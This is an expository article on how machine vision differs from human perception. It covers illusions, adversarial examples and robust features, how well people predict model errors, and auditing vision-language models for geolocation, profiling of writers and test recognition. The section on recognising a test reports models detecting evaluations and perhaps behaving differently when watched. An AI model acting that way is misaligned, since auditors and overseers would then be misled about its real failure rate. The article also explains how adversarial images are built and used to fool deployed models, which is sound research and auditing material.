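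| Observer | Difference between positions after leftward and rightward stripes |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Monkeys (IT activity) | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a video network with feedback | −0.0016° |
| Five networks for still images, with simulated fatigue | between −0.0003° and 0.002° |

The monkey result is less consistent than the table suggests. The shift was clear after rightward stripes (0.71°) but not statistically significant after leftward ones (0.14°). The monkeys also watched the stripes for 3 seconds at a time, while people began with 30 seconds.

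The title of an earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, already reports a bias in SlowFast. That may be compatible with the newer SlowFast result. If the reported spread of 0.024° describes the 40 test pictures, the average shift of 0.019° is about five standard errors from zero. SlowFast may therefore have a consistent bias in the same direction as people's, but 17 times smaller.

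The missing shift is an advantage for a robot arm that has to pick up the object, although Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents it as a blind spot. It is a problem only if a machine must predict where a person will think the object is. Some of the networks also encoded the object's true position more accurately than the IT recordings did, with correlations of up to 0.87 compared with about 0.6 to 0.7.

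### Context and brightness

People judge part of a picture by its surroundings. A grey patch looks lighter on black than on white, and a blurred object is easier to recognise in its usual setting. Networks also depend on context, as the shortcuts in hospital images show, but not always in the same way as people. In experiments on recognising objects in different settings, networks largely reproduced the average effect of each kind of context on people and monkeys, but did not predict which individual images they would find hard.

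*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists several kinds of network that reproduce human brightness illusions, including ones that restore damaged images. This makes sense if such illusions come from learning what natural scenes usually look like. But Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, found that a network can represent an illusion internally without showing it in its output.

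One study tested six image generators that work by removing noise, and three classifiers, on 35 pictures, each containing two patches of identical colour that look different to people. The two patches produced different activity in the middle layers of the generators, and the effect was weaker in the classifiers. Switching off 140 channels (groups of units) that responded to the illusion reduced this difference in the next layer by 43.8%, compared with 4.7% for random channels. The 43.8% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the channels using the same 35 pictures. When they chose the channels without using the picture being tested, the typical reduction was 21.8%.

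Ranka and Chopra then copied the activity produced by an illusion into the processing of a matched picture without one. The pixels of the finished image didn't measurably change. These models encode the illusion, and it affects later layers, but there is no sign that it affects the output. Researchers who looked only at finished images would therefore conclude that the models aren't susceptible to the illusion, even though a probe would indicate that they are.

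### Senses that people lack

Human perception is a convenient standard for judging machines, but a poor guide to everything that could be detected. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a species can sense and act on. His best-known example was the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, drops, and uses touch and warmth to find a place to bite. The colours and sounds around it don't affect its behaviour.

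A machine's Umwelt depends on its sensor and training, and it may overlap more with that of a bee or a shark than with that of its designers:

| Stimulus | An animal that senses it | People | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light | Honeybee | The lens of the eye blocks most of it | Many camera chips respond to some of it unless a filter blocks it |
| Ultrasound | Bat | Hearing stops at about 20 kHz | Many microphones respond to it |
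| Weak electric fields | Shark | No known sense | Layzell's evolved circuits responded to an approaching hand |
| The Earth's magnetic field | European robin | No established sense | The compass chip in a phone |

An auditor who lists only what a person would notice will miss all four.

Magnetoreception, the ability to sense magnetic fields, also closely parallels Layzell's accidental radio. Researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, found that robins in wooden huts on the university campus could not use their magnetic compass. When the researchers shielded the huts from weak radio noise produced by electrical equipment, the birds could orient again. Nothing in the robins' evolutionary history had prepared them for this noise, and the researchers discovered the sensitivity only because it spoiled an experiment. Biologists still disagree about how the compass works.

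Knowing an animal's sensors is not enough to predict what it can tell apart. Mantis shrimps have 12 types of cell for detecting colour, compared with three in most people. But in behavioural tests, they could tell colours apart only when the wavelengths differed by roughly 15 to 25 nanometres, while people often need a difference of only a few. Their visual system probably identifies colours quickly without making fine comparisons. Likewise, a network trained on images from a camera that records many bands of light may learn to ignore most of the differences between those bands.

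### A horse and six pigeons

Animals can also detect things that their trainers never intended to teach them. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reliable only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans was responding to tiny head and body movements that questioners made without noticing. His owner had rewarded correct answers, and Hans could earn the reward more easily by watching the questioner than by doing arithmetic.

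Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to classify images of breast tissue as benign or malignant. The birds reached about 85% accuracy within roughly two weeks and also did well on new images. When trained on suspicious masses in mammograms, however, they learned the training images but failed on new ones, apparently because they had memorised the training images. Someone looking only at the training results could not have told the two cases apart.

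In a study reported by Popular Science in 2026, Gregory DiGirolamo and colleagues trained six pigeons on short videos of CT scans. Half got food for correctly spotting lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, and half for correctly identifying clean scans. The pigeons learned the task and could apply it to new scans. They also responded to emphysema, which damages the lung's air sacs, and ground-glass nodules, which are hazy grey areas, although neither had been part of their training.

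This detection was unplanned, because the birds were rewarded with food for detecting nodules but learned something that also applied to other diseases. DiGirolamo says that to people, these conditions look totally different from ordinary nodules, but Popular Science suggests that all three share a visual sign.

The birds may have recognized a shared sign of disease, but because they were rewarded for clean scans, they may instead have learned what those look like and responded to anything different, including emphysema. Showing them harmless oddities, such as a pacemaker wire or a scan blurred by a patient's movement, would help to separate the two explanations. If they responded to these too, a shared sign of disease would not be needed to explain the results. It would also help to check that the clean and diseased scans came from the same machines, since pigeons can presumably learn a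 scanner's peculiarities as easily as networks do.

DiGirolamo is interested in pigeons because he thinks their vision resembles the unconscious part of ours. In 2025, he and his colleagues reported that when radiologists look directly at a nodule but call the scan normal, their eyes linger on it and their pupils widen. If this response is specific to nodules, it is the human equivalent of a network that encodes an attribute without using it in its answer. A round blood vessel might also hold a radiologist's gaze, so it is important to compare the response to missed nodules with the response to harmless spots that look similar.

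He plans to train medical AI on these eye movements so that it can catch what doctors miss. The training data would then include everything that draws a radiologist's gaze. If radiologists also linger on surgical clips or a hospital's markers, the program could learn to detect those too.

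## Images that people and machines see differently

People devised the silhouettes and illusions in these comparisons. A program can instead search for images on which people and machines disagree. It does this by adjusting the pixels until a network responds in a chosen way. The search can reveal differences that nobody would have thought to test, much as Thompson's evolutionary search found a circuit that no engineer would have designed.

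### Three kinds of constructed image

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people usually don't notice, but enough to make a network change its answer. To produce one, a program works out how each pixel affects the score for some wrong answer, then changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises that score. It repeats this many times, keeping every pixel within a limit, called ε, of its original value.

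Such small changes are enough because they add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Random noise of one brightness step per pixel typically moves the total by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change instead has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the total moves by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. A network that classifies images correctly despite random noise can therefore still fail on a much fainter pattern designed to change its output.

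Model metamers show the opposite problem, in which people notice differences that a network does not detect. Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different wavelengths but look the same. *MAME* uses the word for any physically different inputs that a person or a model processes as equivalent. To make a model metamer, a program starts from noise and changes the pixels until one layer of a network responds as it does to a real photograph. If the match is exact and later layers get their input only through that layer, the network's output must be the same for both images.

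Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise such images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their results for more than a dozen image networks and 16 categories of object. People could still recognise some metamers made from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people classified them correctly at close to the chance rate of about 6%.

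*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that late-layer metamers of standard networks were also hard for other networks to classify, so they partly reflect the quirks of a single network. With a different search method, it found images that other networks recognised far more easily, although these were further from the original photograph. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural, even from late layers. A noise-like metamer shows that a network classifies noise as, say, a bear, but not that such noise would ever occur in use.

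Controversial stimuli are images on which two models disagree. They help show which model is more like people, because good models rarely disagree on ordinary images. If two models are each right 98% of the time, they can disagree on at most 4% of images. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes starting from noise and changing the image until, for example, one model classifies it as a 3 and the other as a 7. If people then call the image a 3, this counts against the second model, and if they call it an 8, it counts against both. The researchers don't need to know a correct answer beforehand. The model that does better may still be a poor model of human vision, since the test only compares it with the other model.

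### Useful features that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns that help a network classify normal images but that people don't notice. If so, these examples are evidence that networks detect patterns their designers didn't plan for.

Their argument relies on two definitions. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x, and let δ be any change within the allowed limit:

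- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- f is robustly useful if the average of min y · f(x + δ) is still above zero, where the minimum is over all allowed changes δ

The earlier training example illustrates the difference with its small but perfectly reliable feature A and its larger but less reliable feature B. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can lower the average for A from 0.1 to −0.1, which reverses its sign, but can only lower the average for B from 0.6 to 0.4. B is therefore more robust, even though A is the better predictor. After step 735, the model relied mostly on A and was always right, but an attacker could have made it wrong every time.

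Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain features like A. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained a network normally.
2. They gave each training image the label of another category according to a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat and "frog" for every dog.
3. They altered each image slightly until the first network gave it the new label. To a person, the cat still looked like a cat.
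4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and their new labels, which people would consider entirely wrong.
5. They tested the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have called almost every normal cat a "deer". It could recognize normal cats only because real photographs of cats also contain the faint patterns that the first network had taken for "cat" in other pictures.

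When Ilyas and colleagues assigned the new labels at random instead, accuracy rose to 63.3%. The visible content was then uninformative about the label, but not misleading.

This account also helps explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data learn similar faint features. Among the five network designs the researchers tried, those that learned more from the seemingly mislabelled images were easier to fool with images made for the original network.

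### Objections

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh objected that the small changes might contain faint traces of features that people can see. With random labels, a simple model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images. He compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure seems to come from another image collection. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which makes the leak more serious. With the fixed rule, the same model reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result from the fixed rule is the stronger evidence.

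Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly, because it had learned to match visible content to the wrong labels.

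Nakkiran also repeated the original version, and the new network followed the hidden changes 23.7% or 33.2% of the time, depending on how he measured their size. With the first measure, it followed the visible content more often (40.4%). The original effect is real, but its strength depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images were nearly all black or all white, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but a network that had memorised the wrong labels failed after changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing such faults would not make adversarial examples disappear, not that useful features were the only cause. Nakkiran's results don't contradict that claim.

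Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the hidden features are useful outside classification. They made versions of an image collection that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, trained several kinds of network on them, and probed the trained networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a classifier trained on non-robust features kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have had with normal images, while a network trained to remove noise kept only 14%. With robust features, the classifier kept 88% and the noise-removal network 86%.

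Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden features resemble shortcuts for one kind of training. But they extracted these features from classifiers, so it is unsurprising that the features suited classifiers best. The result is a reason for auditors not to expect the same hidden sensitivities in a system with a different training target, although the sensitivities are still real in the classifier.

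In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish the two kinds. They measure how much each adversarial change affects four other networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. A value near 0 means the change exploits a blind spot of one network. A value of 1 means the other networks respond as if they had received two normal images from different categories. Weak attacks exploited many blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed useful features.

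A simpler check also worked fairly well. Crawford and colleagues applied the small rotations, crops and colour shifts they had used in training. About 86% of the images designed not to fool other networks went back to their original label, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. An auditor can try the same check on a suspicious answer. If cropping the image slightly changes the answer, a blind spot is the likelier explanation, at least for a network trained on such crops.

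### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers keep altering images to fool the network as it learns and train it on those images with their correct labels. This discourages the network from relying on fragile features. Adversarial training was also the most effective method Feather and colleagues tried for making metamers recognisable, although it did not fully close the gap with people.

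In Crawford and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that normal training on a filtered dataset, meant to contain only robust features, could also produce a robust network. Under these stronger tests, a network trained that way classified only 2.0% of images correctly. Crawford and colleagues found that the filtered dataset still contained fragile features.

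Larger networks and more training data have helped, but progress is slow. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network kept about 74% accuracy under attacks of this size, compared with about 94% on unaltered images. They estimated that people would reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of these images no longer match their original labels, even to a person. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, but the network was still about 16 percentage points below the estimate for people.

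These figures apply only to small photographs and one kind of change. The protection is also limited, since attacks of 32 steps could again change the features the adversarially trained network relied on. Large general models have the same weakness. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported that slightly altered images made GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 describe things from a different picture more than 90% of the time. The researchers made the changes using other models, without access to the ones they attacked. All three models now have successors, so anyone relying on a current system needs to test it.

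### Small changes that affect people

These changes can also affect people somewhat. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first briefly showed 38 people pictures with changes of up to 32 steps per pixel. When the changes were meant to make networks call a dog a cat, people chose "cat" more often than when the researchers had turned the same pattern upside down. The error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Changes this large might simply have hidden important parts of the picture.

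Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used changes of 2 to 16 steps and had no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. The most convincing test used pictures that contained neither of the things people were asked about. One copy of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to choose the first copy when asked which looked more like a cat and the second when asked about a truck. Blur or visible damage can't explain this, because only the question changed.

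The effects were small but consistent. Across all sizes of change, people chose the predicted picture about 53% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the omelette experiment with changes of only 2 steps, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing, these two scores are 0.04 and 0.71, so the network's response was about 18 times as strong.

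People made few mistakes when the researchers asked them to classify single pictures, so the changes did not make them think they were looking at a cat. The results show that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use, although they give these patterns almost no weight in ordinary recognition. This fits Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. Veerabadran and colleagues made their images to fool several networks at once, which would have favoured shared features over the blind spots of a single network. Their results therefore don't show that people are sensitive to such blind spots.

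People's choices also depended on the type of network used to make the images. When they compared images from two network designs, they chose the ones from the design that relied more on shape about 60% to 63% of the time. That design's changes to the images tended to follow the edges of objects.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Someone supervising a machine needs to anticipate its mistakes, even those she would never make herself. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can do this in eight experiments with 1,800 participants recruited online. They told participants that a machine had given images surprising labels and asked them to guess those labels. Many of the images were meaningless patterns that a network had labelled with high confidence as "bagel" or "pinwheel".

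People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. For the harder experiments, Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. When there were 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this figure is easy to misread. Someone who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network too. They recalculated the average agreement for each experiment, and the last column here corrects it for guessing:

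| Images | Options | Agreement | Guessing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with one random label | 2 | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Images like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% | 0.06 |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.47 |
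| Objects with misleading surface textures | 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.19 |

People do better than chance in every row, so they have some insight into the network's answers. But when they have to pick its answer from 48 labels, they are wrong about nine times in ten. Trying to think like a machine made no difference, since agreement was also about 10% when Zhou and Firestone just asked "What is this?" People probably chose the label that looked best to them, which sometimes matched the network's.

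Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels more plausible. For a glowing orange curve that the network had classified as a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. With four such options, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The researchers also made new static-like images for two networks, and people did no better than chance on them.

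Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people can usually decipher visible changes that fool many networks. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 images, each given the same label by at least nine of ten networks. People did well at picking that label when the alternatives were random, but worse than chance when the alternatives were tempting, which is evidence against the conjecture.

The two ways of choosing the alternatives give accuracy figures that suit different jobs. A supervisor who wonders whether a car will misread a speed limit sign has only a few plausible answers to consider. Someone monitoring a system with 1,000 labels has many tempting alternatives, so the lower figures are a better guide. Practice may help, since people improved over the eight trials with static-like images, but that is too few to show how far the improvement would go.

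### Explanations and past successes

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a system's answers helps people predict it. Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) tested this with a system that answered questions about pictures. Explanations such as heat maps didn't help people predict its answers or failures, but becoming familiar with its answers did. Julien Colin and colleagues (2022) found that some saliency maps helped people predict a network that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. None of the maps they tried helped with a network that sorted a wider range of photographs. This may be because a map shows only a location, which was enough when the clue was the background.

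Explanations can also make people overconfident. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) found that people given visual explanations tended to trust a network's answers even when the network was wrong. Working with text and tables of data, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's output. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

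Past successes can mislead in a similar way. If a colleague solves a difficult problem, we expect her to manage an easier one in the same field. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations of a language model after seeing it get one question right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities often didn't fit the pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

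A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4, so using a model helps only if it is right more than 80% of the time. A weak model fails so obviously that nobody uses it, and the result is 0. A better model impresses people by answering a few hard questions correctly, so they give it 100 others. It gets 70 right, and the result is 70 − 4 × 30 = −50.

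Vafa and colleagues studied text, but someone who sees a vision system name a rare orchid may likewise expect it to be able to count the petals. The models in these studies are also older than those in use now, which will fail on different questions. A supervisor can measure her overconfidence about her system by predicting its answers for 50 new images, and recording how sure she is of each prediction, before she runs it. If she is 90% sure on average and right about 35 of the 50, or 70%, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

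## Auditing general-purpose models

A supervisor can use 50 new images to measure how well she predicts a system, provided the system does one job. A general-purpose model, such as a vision-language model that answers whatever a user types, is meant to help with roughly any request. The designers of a disease network could list what it should detect, but an auditor of a general-purpose model has no such list to compare the model's abilities with and has to write one.

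### Writing the list

Images and messages have endless properties, so it is easier to start from consequences. Suppose a letting agency uses a vision-language model to read tenants' repair requests, which often include photographs. The auditor asks what would happen to the tenants if the model detected something, or missed it, and begins with the most serious cases:

| Attribute | If the model detects it | Test with a request | Test without a request |
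|---|---|---|---|
| Scorch marks around a socket | It could prevent a fire | Ask whether anything in the photo is dangerous | Send the photo with a complaint about the curtains |
| Location of the flat | It could expose a tenant in hiding | Ask where someone took the photo | Ask about the boiler and check the answer for place names |
| Tenant's income | Poorer tenants could wait longer | Ask what the writer probably earns | Send pairs of messages that differ only in clues to income |
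| The request is a test | The audit may not reflect normal use | Ask whether the tenant is real | Compare answers to real and invented requests |

Asking the model to identify the attribute tests whether the model can detect it. This test needs several wordings of the request, because a model may refuse one and answer another. A test without the request measures whether the attribute affects the model's ordinary answers.

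Most of these models generate text partly at random, so the auditor also needs to send some messages twice unchanged. Suppose the repair date changes in 18% of 200 pairs with different clues to income, and in 15% of 200 identical pairs. The gap of 3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 3.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The auditor can learn more by checking whether tenants who seem poorer get later dates on average than by counting how often the dates change.

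The auditor then compares the answers with the representation. Probing requires the model's internal numbers. Auditors can get these from open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, but not from most commercial services.

| | The probe finds the attribute | The probe doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked | The model encodes the attribute and can report it | The model may hold it in another format, or work it out while answering |
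| Wrong when asked, or refuses | The model encodes it but doesn't report it | No sign of the ability with this probe and these questions |

Asking the model to explain its answers is a poor substitute for comparing paired messages. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) summarises evidence that models' written reasoning often omits clues that influenced their answers, and omits clues in images more often than clues in text. If the dates differ between the paired messages, income may have influenced the model even if its explanation doesn't mention it.

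No list will be complete. Few people, for example, would have thought to test whether a video generator such as Veo 3 could solve mazes. But three unplanned detections are already documented well enough to include on almost any list.

### Where a photograph was taken

Traditional systems for locating photographs compared each one with a large collection of reference images or assigned it to a region of a map. *GeoShield* (2025) points out that vision-language models can locate photographs although nobody explicitly trained them to. This fits the rule about training, since web captions often name places, and road markings or plants help predict those names.

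*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images similar to social media posts. An auditor who tested only street views would have underestimated the risk to people who share holiday pictures.

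*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with web search on 500 multiple-choice questions that asked for a country and 310 harder questions that asked for a street. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 56.32%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, had 34.71%. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine both kinds of question, and a model can guess a country from a short list much more easily than it can guess a street. They also partly measure the search engine.

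According to *GeoShield*, one study found that OpenAI's o3 located users to street level 60% of the time. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), probably describing the same study, adds that o3 did much better than non-experts on privacy-sensitive photographs.

All these models now have successors, so the letting agency can't use the scores as an upper limit. It should run its own test on photographs like its tenants', mostly of kitchens and boilers. The photographs should be new, because a model with web search might find an old one online. The auditor should also remove the files' metadata, which may include coordinates, and run the no-image control.

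### What a message reveals about its writer

In a message about a dripping tap, a tenant writes, "The plumber can come once I've dropped the twins at school, but Mum needs the stairlift until ten." This also reveals that she has children and that someone in her home has trouble with stairs. A model trained to predict text can do so better by picking up such clues, just as Radford and colleagues' network could by tracking whether a reviewer was pleased.

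*Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this on real Reddit profiles. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, people labeled 520 profiles with age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. The researchers then gave each profile's comments to a model and asked it to infer these attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. When models could make three guesses, the best accuracy was 95%.

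The overall figure doesn't show how much the models inferred beyond what anyone could guess. If 65% of the profiles belonged to men, for instance, always answering "male" would be right 65% of the time. The hand-made labels also limit the test to what people could find out, so it can't reveal clues that only a model would pick up.

In *Beyond Memorization*, language models profiled people in about 1/240 of the time and at a hundredth of the cost of human profilers. If a profile takes a person an hour, a model needs 15 seconds, which makes it practical to profile every tenant in a city. The survey understates this change when it argues that language models speed up something people can already do and don't create a new risk. *Beyond Memorization* also found that removing personal details from the text and training models to behave well did not protect privacy effectively.

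More recent work studies whether models can infer identities as well as attributes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, or to each other, better than earlier methods. The paper used only publicly available models and expresses pessimism about preventing such misuse. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify a text's human or AI author from a single example.

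Because these studies asked the models to make the inferences, they don't show how often a model uses a writer's income or age when the writer only wants a tap repaired. The auditor therefore also needs the paired messages.

### Recognising a test

A model that can tell a test from normal use may behave differently in the test, so the audit may misjudge everything else on the list. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information retrieval task in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later recognised tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and often identified their exact purpose.

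In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. An auditor who measured the rate early in that run would have underestimated the final rate by a factor of about ten.

The rate is also hard to measure from a model's output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models encode with what they write:

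1. They took 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two representations gave them a direction for each layer.
2. They used this direction as a probe on new prompts, half from real conversations and half from a test of honesty. In every model, the best layer had an AUC above 0.7.
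3. They collected 3,000 answers per model to the honesty test and had GPT-5.4 score how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% showed none.
4. They compared the probe's score with the written signs, prompt by prompt, and found almost no relationship.

An AUC of 0.7 is modest, and choosing the best of many layers inflates it. Real conversations and test questions differ in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. But the direction came from prompts that differed only in who was supposedly talking, and random directions did not separate the test prompts in the same way. In the four models where the researchers tried it, adding the direction to the representation also made the answers mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that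 the models encode something about being tested, but they don't show how often this changes the models' behaviour.

A simple formula shows why that matters. Let r be the share of test questions that the model recognises as a test, f its failure rate on questions it doesn't recognise, and g its failure rate on those it does:

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f + r × g

Suppose an auditor measures a failure rate of 1%, and the model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the test questions, its failure rate on the rest is 0.01/0.794, or about 1.3%, which is close to the measured rate. If it recognises 90%, its failure rate on the rest is 10%. Real users would then meet failures at ten times the measured rate, if the model treats them as it treats questions it doesn't recognise as a test. Counting the model's written remarks about testing doesn't settle which case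 applies, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A bad result is usually still worth acting on, though a model that thinks a scenario is fictional could also behave worse than it would with a real person. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The letting agency has one advantage over such evaluators because it can include genuine past requests in its tests, with the tenants' permission, and check whether the model handles them differently from invented ones.

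### Counting line crossings

The kind of model that can tell where a holiday photograph was taken may fail at a task a child can do. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 1,800 pictures of two coloured lines, each with one bend, asking whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. GPT-4o was right 41.6% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 43.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 66.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so GPT-4o's score corrected for guessing was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

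The line crossings were one of seven simple tasks. Another was to count overlapping circles. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, possibly because it had learned the Olympic logo. Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart.

Some newer models score much higher on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average across the seven tasks in 2024, at 77.8%. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 96.7% to 97.0% for three of its Qwen3.5 models, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. These figures are Qwen's own and cover all seven tasks together, not line crossings alone. The test has been public since 2024, so the newer models may have been trained on similar pictures.

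*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test with 17 tasks and five realistic images for each. One task is to follow a curve and list, in order, the labels of the other curves it crosses. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all got 0 of 5 right, while three people made no mistakes. Five images are too few to establish a model's true score, since a model that is right 45% of the time would get 0 of 5 about once in 20 tries. The results for all 85 images are more convincing. GPT-5.5 had the best model score, 10.6%, and Fable 5 had 3.5%, while the people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per image. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 got 2 of the 85 right whether or not it received the image.

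Letting models write and run their own image-processing code raised the scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often missed errors in the results. In a maze of hedges, for example, the code treated a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted a route through it.

Success on one line-tracing test is a poor guide to success on another. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% at following lines through intersections on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, while most other models scored zero. Yet its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got none of Zhang and colleagues' crossing lists right. Overall BabyVision scores in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* range from 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The company's own model scored 43.3%, or 52.3% with code.

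A more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly answered 53.6% of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures, so it clearly uses them, but it failed nearly half the tasks even with them.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

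The models may have the information even when they fail in these ways. In a typical vision-language model, a projector converts the image encoder's output into a format that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer. Information can be lost or go unused at any of these stages.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate at counting line crossings and at telling whether two circles touched, so the encoders contained the information needed for both tasks. Comparing the probes with the complete models slightly favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of such pictures, while the models answered without that training.

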